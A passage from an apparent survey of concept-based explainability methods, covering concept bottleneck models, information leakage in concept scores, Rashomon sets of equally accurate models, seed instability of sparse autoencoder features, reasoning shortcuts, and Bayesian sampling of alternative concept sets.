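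For a bunting photographed in shade, the concept predictor outputs 0.3 for "blue breast", 0.8 for "grey breast" and 0.9 for "cone bill". These values give scores of 2.1 for "bunting" and 2.3 for "catbird", so the model predicts "catbird" with a probability of about 55%. A birdwatcher who sees that the breast is blue sets "blue breast" to 1 and "grey breast" to 0. The scores become 4.9 and −0.9, and the prediction changes to "bunting" with a probability above 99%. Koh and colleagues also corrected related concepts together, since naming the breast's colour answers every yes-or-no question about it.

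On the x-rays, correcting just two concepts reduced the typical error from more than 0.4 grades to about 0.3. Independent models gained the most from corrections because their label predictors had been trained on true concept values. A joint model with too small a $\lambda$ did slightly worse after correction, which suggests that its scores no longer matched the concepts they were named after. The results for birds are optimistic because the corrections came from a program that was always right, not a person, and because the researchers had given every bird of a species the same concept labels.

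Predicting through concepts can also make a model less dependent on the background, though it doesn't remove the dependence. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own type of background for training, then swapped the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network misclassified 63% of the birds, and the CBMs misclassified 48 to 50%. Many species share a concept such as "blue breast", so the concept appears against many backgrounds during training.

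### More than one number per concept

A CBM does poorly when its list lacks a concept that the task needs. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, respond by giving the label predictor a vector for each concept instead of a single number. For every image, the network computes one vector for the concept's presence, $v_i^+$, and another for its absence, $v_i^-$. It also estimates the probability $p_i$ that the concept is present, and then mixes the two vectors:

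$$v_i = p_i\, v_i^+ + (1 - p_i)\, v_i^-.$$

Suppose that for "blue breast" the two vectors are $(2, 1)$ and $(0, 3)$, and that $p_i$ is 0.1. The label predictor receives $(0.2, 2.8)$. If a user who knows that the breast is blue sets $p_i$ to 1, the label predictor receives $(2, 1)$. The researchers randomly replace some predicted probabilities with the true values during training to make such corrections effective.

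Concept embedding models matched or exceeded the accuracy of ordinary networks in the researchers' experiments. But the vectors depend on the image, so the model can pass different vectors to the label predictor for two birds with blue breasts. A user who reads only "blue breast: 1" doesn't see that difference.

### Doing without concept labels

In *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) avoid labelling every image by starting from a trained network. They compute a concept activation vector for each concept from about 50 pairs of example pictures, which can come from another dataset. The score of concept $i$ is the projection of the activations $z$ onto its vector $v_i$, which is $z \cdot v_i / \lVert v_i \rVert^2$. A sparse linear layer, in which most weights are zero or close to it, then predicts the label from these scores.

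If the network is CLIP, a model that places images and text in the same space, the example pictures are unnecessary because CLIP's vector for the word "stripes" serves as the vector for the concept. On CIFAR-10, the original network was right 88.8% of the time, the bottleneck with labelled concepts 77.7%, and the bottleneck with concepts from text 83.3%. Adding a second predictor that works directly from the activations raised the accuracy of the bottleneck with concepts from text to 87.4%, but the concepts don't explain what that predictor contributes.

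A post-hoc CBM replaces the original network's final layer, so it is a new model despite its name. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 11 percentage points lower, which means that many predictions changed. Its concept scores also need checking. In *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence: Metrics and Benchmarks*, Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett (2025) tested post-hoc CBMs on CUB and found that even the concepts with the most influence on a prediction were often absent from the photograph. One cause they identify is that some concepts naturally occur together, so a vector for one may also respond to the other.

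Label-free CBMs, which Oikarinen and colleagues introduced in 2023, automate the choice of concepts as well. A language model lists features that help recognise each class, and filters remove phrases that are too long or nearly repeat a class name or another concept. CLIP scores how well each remaining phrase matches each training image. The developer trains a layer on top of an existing network to reproduce those scores, then a sparse linear layer on top of that to predict the label.

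LaBo, short for "Language in a Bottle", also dates from 2023 and combines a language model with CLIP, but it puts more effort into selecting the phrases. For each class, it starts with a large set $S$ of candidates and looks for a small subset $C$ with a high value of

$$F(C) = \alpha \sum_{c \in C} D(c) + \beta \sum_{s \in S} \max_{c \in C} \text{sim}(s, c).$$

The first sum favours phrases that single out few classes, as measured by $D$. The second rewards variety by adding up every candidate's similarity to the closest chosen phrase, whether or not the candidate itself is chosen. Suppose the candidates for a robin are "orange breast", "rusty orange chest", "grey back" and "thin bill". The two orange phrases have a similarity of 0.9, every other pair has 0.1, and each phrase has a similarity of 1 to itself. Choosing both orange phrases makes this sum $1 + 1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 2.2$, while choosing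 "orange breast" and "grey back" makes it $1 + 0.9 + 1 + 0.1 = 3.0$. LaBo adds phrases one at a time, always taking the one that raises $F$ the most, so it is unlikely to add a near-duplicate.

*Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) also encourages variety within a list. It ranks CUB's concepts by relevance minus redundancy. For example, "grey breast" scores $0.417 - 0.021 = 0.396$. Both methods diversify the concepts within one list, but neither produces a second list.

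### Letting the network supply the concepts

A bottleneck can also learn its own concepts. Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, trace this approach to self-explaining neural networks. One part of such a network extracts concepts from the input, and another assigns each concept a relevance for that input. The network multiplies each concept by its relevance and combines the results to make a prediction. Training uses only the class labels, so the concepts have no names. Koh and colleagues looked for their ten x-ray concepts in a self-explaining network and found them no more accurately than in an ordinary network.

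*Concepts from Representations* (2026) tries to give learned concepts names. The method extracts directions from a trained network's activations, and language models that can process images then describe and score these directions. The method selects a set of the resulting concepts and rebuilds each image's activations from a few of them, and a linear layer predicts the label from the result. The network's activations therefore determine which concepts are available, whereas in a label-free CBM a language model proposes the concepts without using the network.

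Prototype networks replace names with examples. The basic design, ProtoPNet (2019), learns a set of prototypes for each class, each of which is a vector of activations. The network divides an image into a grid of patches, computes the distance $d$ between every patch and every prototype, and keeps the best match for each prototype:

$$s_j(x) = \max_{\text{patches}} \log \frac{d^2 + 1}{d^2 + \epsilon}.$$

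The small constant $\epsilon$ keeps the score finite when the match is exact. For each class, a linear layer computes a weighted sum of the scores. During training, the network regularly replaces each prototype with the closest patch from a training image of the same class, so that a person can look at it. The explanation takes the form "this breast looks like that breast". It doesn't show whether the two match in colour, texture or shape, and two patches can have similar activations without looking alike to a person.

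### One model and one list

Each of these procedures produces one network and one set of concepts. Training minimizes the loss and returns a single pair of predictors. In an ordinary CBM, the list of concepts is fixed before training. Label-free CBMs and LaBo generate many candidate concepts, but the user sees only the selected ones.

Retraining a network with a new random seed doesn't necessarily change its explanations. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) compared CBMs that used the same 22 bird concepts and differed only in their seed. On average, two of these models shared 4.45 of the five concepts with the largest weights for a species. This isn't surprising, since both label predictors were linear and learned from the same true concept labels. Researchers who want different explanations have to search for them deliberately. Rashomon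 CBMs and Proto-RSet look for alternative networks, while Bayesian search looks for alternative lists of concepts.

### How a score leaks

An explanation from a CBM can be trusted only if each concept score represents the concept it is named after and nothing more. Leakage is information about the label that the predicted scores carry beyond the named concepts.

Suppose a model must distinguish the indigo bunting from the blue grosbeak using only two concepts, "blue breast" and "grey breast". Both species have a blue breast, so the true labels for both are 1 for "blue breast" and 0 for "grey breast", and a label predictor that received only these labels could not distinguish the species. But if the concept predictor gives "grey breast" a score of 0.2 for buntings and 0.05 for grosbeaks, the label predictor can identify the species by whether the score exceeds 0.1, even though both scores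 round to 0.

Joint training encourages this. With the usual logarithmic loss, raising the score of an absent concept from 0.05 to 0.2 increases the concept loss by about 0.17. If $\lambda$ is 0.01, the value Koh and colleagues used for birds, this adds only 0.0017 to the total loss, whereas telling the two species apart with certainty instead of guessing lowers the label loss by 0.69.

In practice, concept scores are often fractional. For one bird in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023), "yellow breast" scored 0.25 and "grey back" 0.9998, yet each contributed about 4.6% to the result. A fraction may only reflect uncertainty about the concept, so it doesn't prove leakage. In *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024), the score for "solid breast pattern" helped separate two woodpecker species.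 It was below 0.7 for red-bellied woodpeckers and higher for most red-headed ones, probably because the red-headed woodpecker's breast is plain white, while the red-bellied woodpecker's often has orange spots. This extra information is real and easy to understand, but a user who reads "solid breast pattern: yes" for both birds doesn't get it.

A common definition uses mutual information, $I$, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Concept $i$ leaks label information if

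$$I(\hat{C}_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y),$$

where $\hat{C}_i$ is the predicted score, $C_i$ the true concept label and $Y$ the class label. For the bunting and the grosbeak, if both are equally common, the true value of "grey breast" carries no information about the species, while the score carries one bit, which is everything there is to know. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) uses a simpler measure, the amount by which a model's accuracy exceeds the best that anyone could achieve from the true concepts.

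### Evidence of leakage

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) found in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* that the concepts in a CBM did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input. Sinha and Zhang report a later test in which researchers covered the part of the image that showed a concept, and the models still produced scores for that concept. Species-level labels may contribute to this, because a network can predict these labels well by recognising the species and then outputting the attributes it has learned for that species.

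*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) tested a model on a task where the concepts should have been useless. The model had to decide whether a handwritten digit was odd or even, using only the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5", but the researchers had removed every 4 and 5 from the data. The true concept labels were therefore always "no", and predictions based on them could be at most 50% accurate. The model reached 69%. Joint training can't be the cause, because the researchers trained the concept predictor before the label predictor. They explain that a score such as 0.1 or 0.3 for "is a 4" reflects how far the digit lies from the boundary between 4s and other digits, and this distance differs between odd and even digits.

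*Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) reports an extreme case of leakage in bird classification. A jointly trained model with $\lambda = 0.01$ predicted the right species in 82.1% of images but got all 112 concepts right in only 0.1%. A model whose label predictor received only yes-or-no concept values got the species right in 79.5% of images and all the concepts right in 68.0%. Leakage also undermined corrections, because replacing the scores with true values removed the hidden information too. Jointly trained models still made mistakes even with every concept corrected.

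### Remedies, and a defence of leakage

The most direct remedy is to pass only yes-or-no values to the label predictor. Mahinpei and colleagues warn that this may not be enough, because a moderate number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can together reveal a lot about the input. Using only yes-or-no values also lowers accuracy. Havasi and colleagues attribute part of this loss to predicting each concept separately, which ignores that "fur" and "scales" never occur together. When their model predicted the concepts one after another, each depending on those before it, it got all the concepts right in 81.4% of bird images and the species right in 81.7%. On hospital records, however, each pass through the training data took more than six times as long. According to *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025), later work avoids this slow step-by-step prediction by learning a joint distribution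 over all the concepts.

If the list of concepts is incomplete, predicting those concepts better can't supply the missing information. Havasi and colleagues added a separate side channel for this information, made up of unnamed yes-or-no concepts that the model learns for itself. Users can turn the channel off when they need an explanation in named concepts only. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* instead uses a decision tree as the label predictor and shows where a branch depends on leaked information.

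Newer designs vary widely in how much they leak. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) argues that concept embedding models tend to leak more than standard CBMs because their vectors hold more information. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports results consistent with this, although from a single training run, with label leakage of 0.052 for a CBM, 0.098 for a concept embedding model and 0.108 for a probabilistic CBM. A fourth design, ECBM, scored 0.002, but only because it predicts the label from the image and not from its concepts. A low leakage score therefore doesn't guarantee that the concepts explain the label.

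*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) retrained several models after shuffling the concept labels between images, so that the labels carried no information about the image or its class. A model that remains accurate after this must be getting its information some other way, a problem called leakage. The label-free CBM leaked strongly, while the paper's own model, which accounts for how concepts depend on each other, showed no sign of leakage. Sinha and Zhang compared ten designs on six properties, including resistance to leakage and to small changes in the input, and none had all six.

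Espinosa Zarlenga argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake, since real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. The paper's main example is a model with 22 named bird concepts and 500 unnamed units. During training, an extra loss term penalised label errors that remained after every named concept had been set to its true value. The model identified 73.3% of the birds, compared with 47.6% for an independent CBM with the same 22 concepts. It predicted the concepts almost as well as the independent CBM, and correcting those predictions improved its accuracy. On average, the two models shared 4.3 of their five most heavily weighted concepts for a species, but only 2.0 when the extra term was left out.

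This is good evidence that leakage and useful corrections can coexist, but weaker evidence that the explanation is still adequate. The 500 unnamed units rarely have one of the five largest weights, but many small weights can add up. The gain of 26 percentage points must have come largely from information outside the 22 concepts. Two models of this kind could give the named concepts the same weights and still classify birds for different reasons.

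## Why can several concept explanations be equally good?

Accuracy is a weak test of an explanation because a dataset's inputs and labels usually don't determine which concepts connect them. Networks that rely on different concepts can therefore fit the same dataset equally well.

### The Rashomon set

In 2001, the statistician Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. As Spieker, Betten and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon in the Streets*, recount, Breiman had noticed that models with similar performance could assign quite different importance to the same input features. In 2019, Fisher, Rudin and Dominici gave the idea a precise form. Given a class of models $\mathcal{F}$, a loss $L$, a reference model $\tilde f$ and a tolerance $\epsilon > 0$, the Rashomon set is

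$$\mathcal{R}(\epsilon) = \bigl\{ f \in \mathcal{F} : \mathbb{E}[L(f(x), y)] \le \mathbb{E}[L(\tilde f(x), y)] + \epsilon \bigr\}.$$

The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over every input the model could meet, which nobody can compute. Spieker and colleagues instead use the average loss on validation data that the models did not train on, while some other researchers use the training data.

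Studies also set the boundary differently. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues, 2025) sets a maximum loss directly. *Equally Good, Yet Different* (Woźnica, Rogalska and colleagues, 2026) measures from the best model its software found, with tolerances set as percentages of that model's score. A tolerance of 0.05 can therefore mean five percentage points of accuracy in one study and 95% of the best score in another. The set also depends on the model class $\mathcal{F}$. A recent extension, the CASHomon set, covers several model classes and their training settings at once.

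### An example with two concepts

Suppose that 100 photographs have the label 1 for "tiger" or 0 for "no tiger". Concept $a$ is 1 if stripes are visible, and concept $b$ is 1 if the background is jungle. The label always equals $a$, and the two concepts agree on 95 of the photographs. The other five might show tigers in zoos or a jungle without a tiger. A model predicts "tiger" when

$$w a + (1 - w) b > 0.5,$$

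where $w$ lies between 0 and 1. If the concepts agree, the left side is 0 or 1 whatever the value of $w$, and the prediction is right. If they disagree, the concept with the larger weight decides. Every $w$ above 0.5 therefore scores 100%, and every $w$ below 0.5 scores 95%.

Let the loss be the share of wrong predictions, so the best possible loss is 0. A tolerance of 0.05 then allows every value of $w$, including 1, which ignores the jungle, and 0, which ignores the stripes, although these explain tiger recognition in opposite ways. A smaller tolerance excludes the models that rely mainly on the jungle but still doesn't determine $w$, because a model with weights of 0.51 on stripes and 0.49 on jungle is as accurate as one that uses stripes alone.

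Models with different weights can behave the same way. If the concepts can only be 0 or 1, the models with $w = 0.51$ and $w = 1$ make the same prediction for every photograph. Their predictions can differ when the concept values are fractions. For a half-hidden tiger with 0.6 for stripes and 0.2 for jungle, $w = 1$ gives a score of 0.6 and the prediction "tiger", while $w = 0.51$ gives about 0.40 and "no tiger".

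Procedural multiplicity means that models differ in how they reach their predictions, and predictive multiplicity means that their predictions differ. Woźnica and colleagues use two older measures of predictive multiplicity. Ambiguity is the share of inputs on which at least one model in the set disagrees with the reference model. Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that would change if the reference were replaced by one other model in the set. With $w = 1$ as the reference and a tolerance of 0.05, both are 5%, because all the models whose predictions follow the jungle fail on the same five photographs. If two models each disagreed with the reference on a different five photographs, the ambiguity would be 10% and the discrepancy still 5%. With a smaller tolerance, both measures are zero, although $w$ can still lie anywhere between 0.5 and 1.

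### Three sources of multiplicity

The jungle can replace the stripes because the two concepts are redundant in the data. Collecting inputs on which they disagree reduces this redundancy. If they disagreed on 50 of the 100 photographs instead of five, every model that predicts from the jungle would drop to 50% accuracy and leave the Rashomon set.

More photographs of this kind would not settle the choice between 0.51 and 1, because that choice comes from freedom in the model's parameters. A large network has far more of this freedom than a model with one weight. Some of it does not affect the computation. For example, reordering a layer's neurons together with their connections changes only the order in which the parameters are listed. The rest allows networks to compute the same answers in different ways, or to give the same answers on the data but different answers elsewhere.

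Even a single finished model can have several explanations, because explanation methods involve arbitrary choices. For the model with $w = 0.51$, an analyst who reports the weights gives the jungle 49% of the credit. An analyst who calculates Shapley values from the model's yes-or-no predictions, with zero as the reference value, gives the jungle no credit, because adding "jungle" never changes the prediction.

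Only redundancy and parameter freedom can reveal another way to solve the task. If an analyst reruns a post-hoc method with a new seed and "jungle" disappears from the list, the network still relies on the background as much as before. Changing the explanation method does not change the model, so a hospital or carmaker that wants a model that relies on sounder evidence needs a different one.

### Equally accurate models with different explanations

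Spieker and colleagues measured how much explanations vary across a Rashomon set, using 2,131 scenes from recorded drives. The models used relations between road users, such as "very close", to predict a car's next action, such as steering left slowly. The study ranked input features that people can name, so its results also bear on concept explanations. The researchers trained 100 models made of decision trees and 116 graph neural networks, which process all the objects in a scene together. They kept the training and validation split fixed and varied the random seeds.

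All 100 tree models came within 5% of the best one's performance, and so did 32 of the graph networks. The researchers then ranked each model's features by Shapley value and compared the rankings using Kendall's W, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for no agreement. W averaged 0.32 for the tree models and 0.07 for the graph networks. The tree models' rankings agreed much more on which few features mattered most.

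This disagreement may partly overstate the differences in reasoning, because each ranking describes the object a model picked as the cause of the car's action, and two models may pick different objects. When the researchers counted only correct picks, agreement rose to 0.40 and 0.14. Spieker and colleagues suggest both redundant data and surplus parameters as causes of the disagreement, but their experiment can't separate the two. The lower agreement among graph networks fits surplus parameters, because a network's size is set in advance, while a tree model's size depends on how much it can still learn from the data.

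Donnelly and colleagues varied only the last layer of a prototype network, which turns similarities into a class, and kept the prototypes and the layers that compare them with the image fixed. When they forced one prototype's weight to zero, another's weight roughly doubled and performance stayed similar, even though the two prototypes looked fairly different. Deleting the first prototype from the original explanation would not have shown this, because the rest of the model's reasoning also changed.

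A larger Rashomon set does not necessarily contain more varied explanations. Woźnica and colleagues compared two programs that train and select models automatically, AutoGluon and H2O, on 28 datasets to see how easily someone could choose a model for its explanation instead of its performance, a practice known as x-hacking. For each set of near-optimal models, they found the feature that was among the most important in the largest share of models, and subtracted that share from 1. A value of 0.6 means that no feature is among the most important in more than 40% of the models. AutoGluon produced larger sets with stable explanations, while H2O produced smaller sets whose explanations varied more. The researchers had to cap H2O at 20 models because of memory problems, which may account for some of the difference in size.

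### One network, different seeds

Sparse autoencoders give the clearest evidence that the explanation method itself can produce different explanations, because researchers can keep the network and the data fixed and change only the autoencoder's initial weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders, each with about 32,000 features, on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. Both received the same 8 billion tokens in the same order.

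Features have no natural order, so the researchers matched them with the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs each feature in one autoencoder with exactly one in the other to maximize total similarity. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle. They paired the features twice, once by the directions that detect features and once by those that rebuild the activations. A feature counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a cosine of at least 0.7 (an angle of at most about 45 degrees).

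By this test, the two autoencoders shared only 42% of their features. For a larger autoencoder, with 131,000 features on a layer of Llama 3 8B, the share was 30%. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine seeds on Pythia, about 35% of an autoencoder's features appeared in none of the other eight. Many of the unshared features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, but its cosine similarity to its assigned partner in the other run was only 0.10. So an analyst who trains one autoencoder and finds no feature for a concept can't conclude that the network doesn't represent that concept.

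The instability also occurs in vision models. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) compared four runs that differed only in their seed, and calculated the average cosine similarity between features from different runs after pairing them as closely as possible. The table shows the results for the image model DINOv2. TopK is a type of sparse autoencoder that keeps a fixed number of the strongest features for each input.

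| Method | Stability between seeds | Variation in the activations reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Convex non-negative factorisation | 0.933 | 55.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder with a penalty on active features | 0.710 | 83.9% |
| TopK sparse autoencoder | 0.542 | 89.5% |
| Relaxed archetypal autoencoder | 0.927 | 89.3% |

Fel and colleagues' archetypal autoencoder requires each feature's direction to be a weighted average of real activations, or close to one. For this purpose, the researchers condensed the activations of the training images into 32,000 cluster centres. The restriction removes most of the variation between seeds and barely worsens reconstruction. But stability doesn't show that the features are the right ones, since always using the same seed also gives perfect stability. Better evidence comes from a test on collages of four known objects, in which the researchers checked whether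 each object had its own feature. On DINOv2, the archetypal version scored 0.94, compared with 0.81 for TopK.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) asked in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* what happens to the features that fail to reappear. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on a layer of the language model GPT-2 and found that a feature reappeared in another run about 75% of the time on average. This figure is not directly comparable with the 42% above, because they used a different model and a smaller autoencoder and compared only the directions that rebuild the activations. About 52% of the features appeared in at least 95% of the runs, while about 10% appeared in 5% or fewer.

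The unstable features had much less effect on the network's predictions, which changed only slightly even when the researchers removed four unstable features for every stable one to allow for how rarely the unstable ones are active. Unstable features often responded to surface details such as punctuation or fragments of words. Together, though, they occupied nearly the same subspace in every run. Similarly, the two pairs of concept directions in the earlier factorisation example are different but span the same plane. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data in which 20 of 100 true features lay in one plane. The autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly, but those in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This shows that a shared subspace can cause instability, but not that it causes all the instability in real models.

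More training helps only up to a point. In the GPT-2 experiment, the unstable share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders trained on less data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of autoencoder on the language model Gemma 2 2B, 2% of features closely matched the reference after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million, although reconstruction was already close to the reference at 5 million. Good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that an autoencoder has found a reproducible set of concepts.

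Ghosh and colleagues also prove that the features must eventually match if the autoencoders have the same training objective, enough data and a training procedure that finds a best solution, and if all the best solutions contain the same features, apart from their order. More data can't make the last condition true when several sets of features reconstruct the activations equally well.

Autoencoders can produce readable features even from a model that has learned nothing. Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random parameters. The features scored high for interpretability, but few of them reappeared with another seed. Comparing seeds can therefore expose a failure that reading the descriptions would miss.

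### Right labels from the wrong concepts

Some alternatives match the labels only because their concepts don't mean what their names suggest. *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem in neuro-symbolic models, where a network predicts the concepts and a logical rule turns them into a label. In one example, a car must stop if it detects a pedestrian or a red light. If the network mistakes every pedestrian for a red light, the car still stops every time. But if the same network is used in an emergency vehicle that is allowed to pass red lights, the vehicle could hit a pedestrian.

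This is a reasoning shortcut. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) defines it through a function $\alpha$ that turns the true concepts $g$ into the predicted ones. In the simplest case, with $\beta$ as the rule, a shortcut satisfies

$$\beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta(g) \text{ for every } g \text{ in the data}, \qquad \alpha(g) \neq g \text{ for some } g.$$

Leakage, by contrast, adds hidden information to a concept score that may otherwise be correct. In a shortcut, the concept itself is wrong.

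*Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) studies a task in which a model sees two handwritten digits and predicts whether their sum is odd. The model can take a shortcut by reading every even digit as 0 and every odd digit as 1. It would then read 6 and 3 as 0 and 1 and still answer correctly, so the labels don't determine which concepts it learns. With digits from 0 to 4, the researchers count 64 shortcuts if the model is given the rule for getting from digits to answers, and about 100,000 if it also has to learn that rule, as concept bottleneck models do.

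Models take these shortcuts in practice. The researchers trained a concept bottleneck model without concept labels and scored it using F1, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1. When the label was the sum of the digits, which permits no shortcuts, the model scored 0.98 on labels and 0.99 on concepts. When the label was only odd or even, it scored 0.90 on labels but 0.09 on concepts. All six kinds of model they tested on this task scored at least 0.90 on labels and below 0.5 on concepts.

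The shortcuts also fail on new combinations. In another experiment, the training data contained no pairs with an even digit before an odd one. The bottleneck model scored 0.99 on familiar combinations and 0.01 on the missing ones. Adding labels for every concept raised the second score only to 0.40, and it took further training on the correct rule to reach 0.97. Concept labels determine what the concepts mean but not how the model uses them. Bortolotti and colleagues note that when two concepts are strongly correlated, as with the stripes and the jungle, the label predictor can use either.

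Concept labels take a lot of work to produce, so researchers have looked for easier ways to rule out shortcuts. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) uses one labelled image of each digit as an anchor to choose between assignments that fit the rule equally well. Developers can also set the concepts before training, as Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) did for a language model in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*.

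Marconato and colleagues instead use the alternatives to identify unreliable concept predictions. Their method, BEARS, trains several concept predictors in turn, rewarding each for correct labels and for concept predictions that differ from those of earlier predictors. It then averages their predictions, so concepts on which they disagree get low confidence. On real driving images, a single model scored 72% on actions but only 34% on concepts, despite very high confidence in its concept predictions. The average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 84 percentage points, which BEARS reduced to 58. On a digit task in which the data determined only the meaning of 0, BEARS's predictions were uncertain for every digit except 0.

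This uncertainty can also help decide which objects to label. In a task with coloured shapes, the researchers requested concept labels for the objects the model was least certain about. With BEARS, 50 labels raised concept accuracy above 90%. Choosing objects by a single model's confidence worked no better than choosing them at random, and both levelled off at around 75%.

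## How can alternative sets of concepts be sampled and selected?

A Rashomon set can hold far more models than anyone could compare, and many are nearly the same. To offer an expert a real choice, a method has to find many accurate sets of concepts and then pick a few that differ. Brown and colleagues treat finding and picking as separate steps, so one can see what each contributes.

### Drawing many models and keeping a few

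Their method trains concept bottleneck models on data that have labels $y$ but no concept labels. Let $\theta$ stand for the parameters that turn inputs $x$ into concepts, and $\phi$ for those that turn concepts into labels. By Bayes' rule,

$$p(\theta, \phi \mid x, y) \;\propto\; p(y \mid x, \theta, \phi)\, p(\theta)\, p(\phi).$$

This distribution, called the posterior, gives high probability to parameters that predict the labels well and seemed plausible before anyone saw the data. Each value of $\theta$ defines a set of concepts, so drawing many values from the posterior gives many candidate explanations.

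The researchers draw the sample with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which treats the parameters as the position of a ball on a hilly surface where the valleys have high posterior probability. The program gives the ball a random push, follows its path for a few short steps, and records where it ends up before pushing it again. In a long enough run, the ball visits each region in proportion to its probability. Brown and colleagues followed each push for three steps of size 0.001 and restarted the process ten times from new positions. With paths this short, a run probably stays close to where it began, so much of the variety may have come from the restarts.

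Next, the method discards every model whose accuracy falls below a chosen threshold. The remaining collection $\mathcal{C}$ still contains many near-copies, and the last step chooses $M$ proposals from it. The greedy version starts with a random proposal and keeps adding the one whose nearest neighbour among those already chosen is farthest away:

$$\mathcal{P} \leftarrow \mathcal{P} \cup \Bigl\{ \arg\max_{\hat c \in \mathcal{C}} \; \min_{\tilde c \in \mathcal{P}} D(\hat c, \tilde c) \Bigr\}.$$

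Here $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of chosen proposals and $D$ is the distance between two proposals. Suppose there are ten photographs, $D$ counts the photographs on which two concepts differ, and "stripes" is chosen first. "Jungle" differs from "stripes" on four photographs, "orange" on three and "dark stripes" on one, so the rule adds "jungle" second. If "orange" differs from "jungle" on seven photographs, its nearest chosen concept is "stripes", at a distance of three. "Dark stripes" is at a distance of one from "stripes", so the rule adds "orange" next.

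The other version uses k-means to sort the proposals into $M$ clusters and keeps the proposal closest to each centre, which favours typical proposals. The accuracy threshold matters more for the greedy rule, which favours extreme proposals, because a model with meaningless concepts can be very far from all the others.

Brown and colleagues tried four formulas for $D$: Euclidean distance, absolute difference, cosine similarity, and "percent disagreement", which counts the inputs on which the rounded concept values differ. A later section covers their flaws.

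An expert may like one concept in a proposal and reject the rest, so the method can also split the sampled sets and propose single concepts. Once the expert accepts a concept $c_i$, the method samples again from $p(c \mid x, y, c_i)$ so that the new proposals complement it. The expert can repeat this until the model is accurate and understandable enough.

### Two tests with known answers

The first test used artificial data for which the researchers knew every valid explanation. They placed six clusters of 200 points each in a hexagon and gave every point one of two labels. A straight line that separates some clusters from the others must pass through two of the six gaps between neighbours. This allows 15 different lines, each of which is a possible concept. Classifying the points takes at least three concepts, and seven combinations work.

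The second test used 2,252 time points from MIMIC-III, a collection of hospital records. The inputs were heart rate, blood pressure, temperature, respiratory rate and oxygen saturation. For each measurement, the researchers defined one concept: whether it had passed a clinical threshold. They set the label to "urgent" when at least two measurements had passed their thresholds. In both tests, a proposed concept counted as correct if it matched a true concept or its opposite with an F1 score of at least 0.9.

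| Selection rule | Hexagon: valid sets in 20 proposals | Hexagon: single concepts in 20 proposals | Hospital: proposals needed to find the true set | Hospital: other concepts found after fixing respiratory rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, Euclidean | 6 of 7 | 9 of 15 | 1 | 1 of 4 |
| Greedy, percent disagreement | 6 of 7 | 9 of 15 | 2 | 2 of 4 |
| Greedy, absolute | 5 of 7 | 9 of 15 | 1 | 2 of 4 |
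| Greedy, cosine | 1 of 7 | 9 of 15 | 1 | 2 of 4 |
| K-means, Euclidean | 1 of 7 | 11 of 15 | 2 | 1 of 4 |
| K-means, cosine | 1 of 7 | 11 of 15 | 3 | 1 of 4 |

The method found at most six of the seven sets in the artificial data, although Brown and colleagues write in their abstract that it finds all possible concept representations. They also conclude that the choice of distance makes only a minor difference. Most results in the table support this, but greedy selection found six valid sets with Euclidean distance and only one with cosine similarity.

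K-means found more single concepts than greedy selection, but only one valid set. The researchers suspect that a cluster can mix proposals for two different true concepts, so that its centre lies between them and matches neither. Because every concept in a set has to match, one such centre makes the whole set invalid.

On the hospital data, every rule found four of the five concepts among 20 single-concept proposals, missing only blood pressure. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that one to three proposals were enough to recover the true set. The matching criterion may explain the discrepancy, because it required every proposed concept to match a true one but did not require a match for every true concept. A set without blood pressure might therefore have passed.

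Accepting a concept did not help on these data. When the researchers conditioned on a concept in the hexagon, every rule found both valid sets that contained it. In the hospital records, the unguided search found three of the four concepts other than respiratory rate, but the search conditioned on respiratory rate found only one or two.

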